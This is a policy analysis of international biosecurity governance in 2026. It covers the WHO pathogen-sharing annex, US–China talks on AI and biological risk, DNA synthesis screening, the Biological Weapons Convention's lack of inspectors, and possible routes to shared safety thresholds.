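The dispute limits the value of surveillance, because a government may have no duty under the annex to share a new virus that a laboratory in its country detects. Ramakrishnan reports broad agreement on four steps. A country would identify the pathogen and assess its risk, notify WHO, release samples and sequences through approved bodies, and attach permanent identifiers to them so that others could trace their use. Negotiators had not agreed whether any of these steps would be compulsory.

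Many countries, especially richer ones, want governments to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. The European Union wants to prevent governments from keeping quiet about such a pathogen by arguing that it poses no active risk. Other countries say scientists may find a new virus in a remote animal population where it threatens nobody, so they want to complete a risk assessment before notifying WHO.

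If infections double every five days, an outbreak will quadruple during a ten-day assessment, before anyone abroad hears of it. But a 24-hour rule could send WHO many unconfirmed findings, especially from metagenomic sequencing. The negotiators have not agreed whether the annex should cover a pathogen that was "previously unknown or undetected", which is the kind that metagenomic surveillance is meant to find.

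A confidential warning within a day, followed by wider sharing once the laboratory had confirmed its result, would reduce both problems. But governments would still have reasons to stay silent. After scientists in southern Africa reported the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus in November 2021, many countries restricted travel from the region within days. A country that shares a sequence can also lose most of its bargaining power, because companies no longer need a physical sample to start designing a vaccine. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's sequence.

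Rich countries can test aircraft waste and arriving travellers to get some viral sequences without an international agreement, which makes them less dependent on other governments. But they would get these sequences only after infected people had begun travelling by air.

### The United States outside WHO

The United States says its withdrawal from WHO took effect on 22 January 2026. It also rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations, the main binding rules on how countries report and respond to health emergencies. The agreement will not bind it unless it joins.

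American companies could still sign contracts with WHO, but the US government could restrict exports or buy the first doses for Americans, having made no promise under the agreement to respect WHO's share. The US absence strengthens the poorer states' argument against anonymous access, because if access were anonymous, an American company could use a sequence from Kenya or Indonesia without the company or its government owing anything in return. WHO has also lost its largest government donor, which makes it harder to pay for the laboratories and staff that a sharing system would need.

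President Trump justified the withdrawal by criticising WHO's handling of COVID-19 and the size of US contributions. Opponents of the agreement elsewhere worry about national control. Rebel News complains that Canada's cabinet could ratify it without a vote in Parliament, though the same article notes that the agreement does not let WHO impose lockdowns or vaccine mandates.

The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without a final annex. Governments plan three more rounds between January and March 2027 and hope to adopt the annex in May 2027, a year later than they first intended. They cannot sign or ratify the Pandemic Agreement until they do (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, 2026). The agreement needs 60 ratifications to take effect. Even if negotiators meet their deadline, the first signature will come more than five years after the talks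 began.

### Why DNA screening might come first

The US–China talks are about how to stop one country's precautions from failing because the other has none. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, recommends that the two governments start with synthesis screening because it is narrow, is fairly easy to verify and places little burden on AI developers.

Its argument depends on a difference between screening and arms control. A country that limits its weapons while its rival cheats ends up weaker, whereas screening makes a country somewhat safer even if no other country adopts it. Each government can therefore act for its own reasons, show the other what it has done and build trust gradually. If both governments agreed, an outside tester could check the screening by placing harmless orders that should trigger a review.

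China's 34% share of DNA suppliers is a share of companies, not of DNA sold. ChinaTalk estimates that firms with roughly 80% of global capacity already screen voluntarily. They include two of the best-known Chinese suppliers, BGI and GenScript, both members of the industry consortium. A joint US–China rule would therefore matter most for the smaller companies that do not screen.

ChinaTalk also cites an estimate by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, that every £1 Britain spends on screening would avert £3.50 in losses. Any such figure depends heavily on the assumed chance of a pandemic caused by synthetic DNA. The low cost of the checks is a stronger argument for screening than this estimate.

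China may find it easier than the United States to confirm who is buying DNA, because the Chinese state already verifies the identity of most of its population. But knowing who a buyer is does not establish why they want the DNA, and a Chinese identity system cannot be used to verify a buyer in Brazil.

### Chinese law, risk grades and open models

According to ChinaTalk, parts of China's Biosecurity Law, which took effect in April 2021, could support a national screening requirement. The law divides biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk. It also requires buyers of listed equipment and biological agents to register their purchases so that officials can trace them. Individuals may not buy or hold the listed items. The government could extend these rules to hazardous synthetic DNA by adding it to the list, which would probably be quicker than passing a new law.

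China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, proposes grading AI risks by how people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. The framework lists the possible misuse of knowledge about biological weapons as a concern, but it is guidance and does not limit how much biological help a model may give.

These criteria differ from the capability thresholds of American companies. A specialised biological model with 200 users might receive a lower grade for scale than a chatbot with 200 million users, even if the chatbot has little biological ability and a few of the biological model's users could do great harm with it. The Chinese approach makes sense for harms such as fraud, which grow with the number of users, but regulators would need to give much more weight to ability when one successful misuse could cause a pandemic.

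Many leading Chinese developers release open-weight models. ChinaTalk reports that Chinese frontier models are comparable to leading Western ones on tests of biological abilities that have both peaceful and harmful uses, but have much weaker safeguards. Marshall and colleagues' results for DeepSeek support the claim about safeguards. The claim about ability is less certain because it rests on test scores alone.

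China could require its companies to test models before publishing their weights, which the United States cannot do. Such a rule would also protect people in other countries, but China has less reason to adopt it while promoting open models as part of its industrial strategy. DNA screening is an easier request because it would not interfere with that strategy, though it would not help if a user of an open model already had the necessary biological material.

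### What the autumn 2026 talks covered

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. They agreed to set up a dialogue on AI, and the United States proposed that each country notify the other of national security incidents. US export controls were not on the AI agenda, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reports that Bessent then said he wanted both sides to agree on the leading dangers, and that he mentioned uncontrollable AI agents and non-state actors.

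Presidents Trump and Xi confirmed the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents at their summit in Washington that week. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that these arrangements have no enforcement or verification and compares them to the voluntary measures the United States and the Soviet Union used to reduce misunderstandings during the Cold War.

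Before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent expected them to exchange advice on testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). Afterwards, he announced an agreement that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In its account, China also promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

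Biological risk has remained a minor topic in these talks. The Straits Times lists people using AI to help build biological weapons among the dangers that concern both countries, and Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) describes the same concern in unofficial meetings between American and Chinese experts. But the reported commitments from the two summits do not single out biology or mention DNA screening.

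The incident channel could still help if the governments defined an incident broadly enough. If the contaminated sewage sample that puzzled American experts in 2025 had come from near a Chinese military laboratory, some officials might have suspected a weapon. A direct line would let officials ask about such a finding before accusing anyone. The two countries would have to decide how much evidence justified a call, and that threshold could be fairly low if the calls stayed confidential.

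Suspicion between the two governments is growing in other areas. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to AI chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect these curbs to test the improvement in relations. Both governments have also proposed limits on biotechnology deals. Arnold & Porter's *U.S. Treasury Department And China’s MOFCOM Propose Restrictions On Biotechnology Transactions* (2026) reports that the American proposal would bar many US investments and joint ventures with Chinese biotechnology firms. The proposal would not forbid cooperation on screening, but it would give the companies fewer reasons to trust each other.

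### A ban without inspectors

Both countries belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins in types or quantities that lack a peaceful or protective justification. They also promise not to acquire weapons or equipment for delivering them. Members must prevent these activities on their own territory. The ban covers agents regardless of how they are made, including those designed with AI.

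The threshold in the Biological Weapons Convention is based on purpose rather than quantity. A laboratory may grow a dangerous virus to test a vaccine but not to prepare an attack. This keeps the ban relevant as technology changes, but it makes violations hard to prove. The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after joining the convention.

Member states tried to fix this weakness with a protocol that would have created an inspection body. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would not reliably catch cheats and could expose commercial secrets and biodefence work. Members are still meant to exchange yearly declarations about their activities, with help from a small support unit in Geneva, but many do not submit them. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent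 members can veto action.

Trump revived the subject in September 2025, when he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". He did not explain how it would work. An AI system could compare a country's declarations with scientific papers in many languages, equipment purchases and satellite images, and look for discrepancies that a small staff would miss.

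The main difficulty is judging intent. Nathan Paxton argues in NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* that the use of a biological tool reveals almost nothing about its user's purpose. In September 2026 Anthropic published cases of misuse that could support weapons development. To judge what the users intended, it considered technical details, such as the pathogen, and social ones, such as the credibility of the institution and whether users had hidden their location. In one case, its model gave information because the research had both peaceful and harmful uses and was explicitly about weakening a pathogen. An inspector looking at trade records will find intent even harder to judge than a company that can read the conversations.

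False accusations would also be common. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a system examined 10,000 laboratories, five of which were working on weapons. If it caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would produce four or five correct warnings and about 100 false ones. These warnings could help decide where to ask questions, but someone would then need the authority to visit the laboratories, and the convention has no inspectors.

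Scientists from Tianjin University, Johns Hopkins University and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, completed the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines in 2021. The ten principles ask scientists and institutions to consider possible misuse throughout a project, train staff and weigh the risks of publishing results. Countries could use them to write codes of conduct without first settling the argument over inspections. The guidelines would reach laboratories that a treaty body never visits, and their joint Chinese and American origin makes them easier for both governments to support. But they are voluntary and would not stop a government that had ordered its scientists to build a weapon.

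### Four routes to common thresholds

| Route | What it could settle | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Binding duties and, in principle, a common risk threshold | Governments must consent, and the United States opposes global AI rules |
| Technical standard | How to screen DNA or test a model | Companies can ignore it unless a law or contract requires it |
| Market access | What foreign companies must do to sell in a large market | It depends on national law and misses those who do not need that market |
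| Mutual recognition between AI institutes | Which tests each country accepts | Secrecy, distrust and little power to block a release |

A treaty offers the most legitimacy because governments accept its duties openly, but it is the slowest route. At the Shenzhen meeting, Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The struggle over the WHO annex suggests that even a sympathetic US government would need years to negotiate one. A treaty on AI would also have to describe dangerous abilities in terms that stay useful over several generations of models.

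Technical standards avoid some of that politics. Mehta and Hopkins recommend aligning US screening rules with those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose 2024 standard for gene synthesis includes biosecurity screening. A supplier in Shenzhen could follow the same procedure as one in San Francisco without either government conceding anything. Standards work best for methods, such as how to measure a screener's error rate. An ISO committee has no more authority than NIST to decide how many missed orders the public should tolerate.

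Market access could work faster for DNA, because the US pressure on foreign suppliers that Mehta and Hopkins describe needs no diplomatic agreement. The November policy is too narrow to apply that pressure fully. A law covering all buyers would have more influence abroad, but it could lose that influence if political conflict pushed Chinese suppliers out of the American market, because they would then have no US sales to protect.

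The EU requires foreign developers to follow its AI rules if they offer models in the EU. This puts pressure on companies that want European customers, but much less on a developer that releases its model weights for free and has no business in Europe.

Mutual recognition would let one country's AI institute accept another's test results. American and European drug regulators already rely on each other's factory inspections, which saves them from inspecting the same plant twice. AI institutes in several countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan, cooperate on testing methods through an international network, but China is not a member. Such cooperation is hard in biology because a good test may contain dangerous information and may require access to a model without its safeguards. Institutes that accept the same test score could also disagree about how to respond to it.

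The exchange on model testing that Bessent proposed would be a sensible place to try this. American and Chinese institutes could begin with a model whose weights are already public, so neither side would have to reveal an unreleased one. They could run the same harmless biology questions and compare their results, which would show whether they could trust each other's measurements before they tried to agree on a limit.
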